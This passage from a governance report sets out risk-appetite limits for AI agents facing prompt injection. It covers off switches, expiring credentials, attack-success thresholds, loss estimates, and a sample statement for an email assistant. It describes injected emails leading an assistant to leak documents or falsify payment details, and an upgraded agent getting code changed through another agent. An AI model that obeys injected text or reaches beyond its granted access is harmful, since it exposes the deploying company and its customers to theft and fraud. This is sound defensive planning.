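| No agent runs without an owner and a working off switch | Call the owner and try the switch | An owner who does not understand the risk |

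The first limit applies to any agent with Willison's "lethal trifecta". The company has to test for the trifecta as well as read the settings, because settings can be misleading, as Rovo's were. The approval step is the weakest part. An auditor can confirm it exists, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean people have stopped reading the proposals.

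Standing production credentials are keys that open live business systems and stay valid between tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing them with keys that expire when the task is complete. Clinton goes further by keeping connector keys out of the environment where the agent runs. A separate program adds them to each request, so an injection cannot make the agent reveal them, though it might still make the agent misuse the connection.

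The third limit is easier to meet than a rule against all known flaws because it allows some exposure until a patch deadline and none after. Many organisations would still struggle to meet it, given how few of the flaws in CISA's catalog they fully fixed in 2025.

Both governments and industry support the off switch. The UK centre wants organisations to be able to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). EFR (2026), a paper on agents in finance, recommends circuit breakers for high-impact actions. An organisation should test the switch on a running agent, because a switch that only prevents new sessions would not stop an attack already in progress.

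Organisations can also set an agent's access to particular data or actions at zero. One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3 that never receives salary figures or bank details. It gets reference numbers instead, and separate secure hardware does the calculations. Injected text can't make the agent reveal a salary it has never received, but the company still has to protect the hardware and control which operations the agent can request.

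Another case study shows how the choice of actions to automate can go wrong. The software company Dayos lets an agent handle about 60% of its internal IT requests without an engineer. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. It handles password resets and access requests on its own because Dayos considers them reversible. But changing a password again does not undo what a thief read while he had access.

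### Limits that need a threshold

No inspection can establish that the success rate of attacks is zero, so a company has to choose a rate it will accept and test its agents against that rate. IBM suggests prompt injection thresholds as one indicator a company could track within its risk appetite. For each threshold, the company has to specify the attacker's goal, the number of attempts and whether testers can revise their attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, so a company should not give an agent wider access just because it passed a test.

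The possible loss needs its own threshold, because the same success rate can be trivial for one agent and ruinous for another. A simple estimate of the yearly loss is:

hostile messages × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the email assistant passes the earlier test of 1,000 attempts without a failure. Attacks could still plausibly succeed up to 0.3% of the time, so if 10,000 hostile messages arrive in a year, up to about 30 could succeed. Those 30 would cost £1.5 million at £50,000 each, but £15,000 at £500 each. Showing that the success rate is 100 times lower would take about 100,000 attempts without a failure, while moving the most valuable documents out of the assistant's reach might take an afternoon.

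The third threshold is the time staff need to detect and stop an attack. Clinton compares a misbehaving agent to an insider attack and cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain insider incidents, which is far too slow for an agent. If the email assistant can send 10 messages an hour and staff take 90 minutes to stop it, an attacker can send up to 15 messages. This limit helps against mass phishing, but it would not protect the price list, which the attacker could send out in the first message.

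David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can give early warning. An assistant that repeatedly tries to open forbidden files deserves investigation even if it never succeeds. There may be no warning if the attackers have already practised on their own copy of the product.

### Accepting the risk that remains

A company is neglecting a risk, not accepting it, unless someone with the authority to bear the loss has decided to run the agent anyway. Clinton wants an executive risk council and an up-to-date risk register to support such decisions. AIUC, an AI underwriting company, recommends that the person responsible for a high-risk deployment document its benefits, controls, tests and residual risk, and that someone independent then validate them. Independent validation matters because a sales manager whose team saves hours each week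 has a reason to judge the assistant safe.

The acceptance of a risk should also expire. In November 2025 Clinton's team moved its incident-response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent identified the cause and, having no access to the code itself, asked another agent on Slack that did have access to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so the controls worked. But the first agent could now get code changed through the second, which the original assessment had not considered. A company therefore needs to review its decision when the model changes, even if every setting stays the same. IMDA includes model updates among the changes that should trigger a review.

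### A sample statement for the email assistant

The following risk appetite statement is an illustration with invented figures. It splits the assistant's work into two modes so that neither has all three of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Summary mode | The assistant may read the employee's mail and the sales folder. It reports only to him. |
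| Reply mode | The assistant may read one correspondent's messages and documents which that person is entitled to see. It drafts a reply for the employee to send. It has no memory of summary mode. |
| Limits at zero | The assistant never sends mail itself. Its answers never load outside images or contain outside links. No key outlasts its task. No flaw stays unpatched more than 14 days after a fix appears, or 3 days if attackers are using it. |
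| Attack success | Each quarter, testers make 600 attempts in each mode and revise their attacks as they go. At most 6 may produce a harmful draft, and at most 60 may put a false amount, date or bank detail in a summary. |
| Possible loss | No single incident may cost more than £20,000. |
| Time | Security staff must detect an attack within an hour and stop the assistant within 15 minutes of detecting it. |
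| Compensating controls | The employee checks amounts, dates and bank details in the original email before acting. Payments above £20,000 need a second person's approval. Logs record the assistant's actions separately from the employee's. |
| Owner | The head of sales accepts the remaining risk. The security team runs the tests and may switch the assistant off without her consent. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, tools or instructions. The assistant stops unless the owner renews the statement. |
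| Triggers for withdrawal | A breach of any limit, a confirmed leak or fraudulent payment, a published attack that works on the product and has no fix, or an off switch that fails its test. |

Reply mode follows the design rule that David C recommends. If the stranger asks for the confidential price list, the assistant cannot open it, because the company would not let the stranger see it. An employee who wants to send the list to a genuine customer has to attach it himself. He also loses one of the assistant's more useful features, automatic replies while he is away.

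The test limit is looser for falsified summaries than for harmful drafts because falsified summaries are harder to prevent. In Gong and colleagues' tests, even Claude Opus 5 was easier to push into a wrong result than into a harmful one. A company that allowed only 1% of attacks to falsify a summary would probably have to withdraw the assistant or make its tests easier. The limit on harmful drafts is inexact, because six successes in 600 independent attempts, a measured rate of 1%, are consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

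The £20,000 limit relies on the payment system, which requires a second approval above that amount. This approval rule does not cover several smaller payments to the same fraudster, so the company would also need a limit on their total. The rule also does not limit losses from other mistakes, such as missing a contract deadline, so the head of sales would have to check that those losses stayed within the limit too.

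### The statement under the three readings

If zero tolerance means that every known vulnerability needs some mitigation, the company complies, as it would with a filter alone.

If zero tolerance means that only negligible risk may remain, the answer depends on the type of harm. The risk of data theft is small if both modes work as described, because the assistant cannot send anything in summary mode and has little worth stealing in reply mode. The risk from false summaries is larger. Suppose 1,000 hostile messages a year try to falsify payment details and 100 succeed, which is the 10% maximum that the statement allows in tests. If the employee catches 95 of the false summaries, the other five would cost £100,000 at £20,000 each. Few companies would call that negligible, so the company would have to stop using summaries for payment details or require a second approval for every payment to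 a new account.

If zero tolerance means having no known vulnerabilities, the company does not comply, because the model can still follow instructions in an email. If the company defined the vulnerability more narrowly, it could say that the two modes stop a stranger from obtaining confidential documents. That claim would be fair in the price list case, provided that tests of both modes found no other way for the data to leak, but it would not cover the supplier who gets the assistant to report a false payment deadline.
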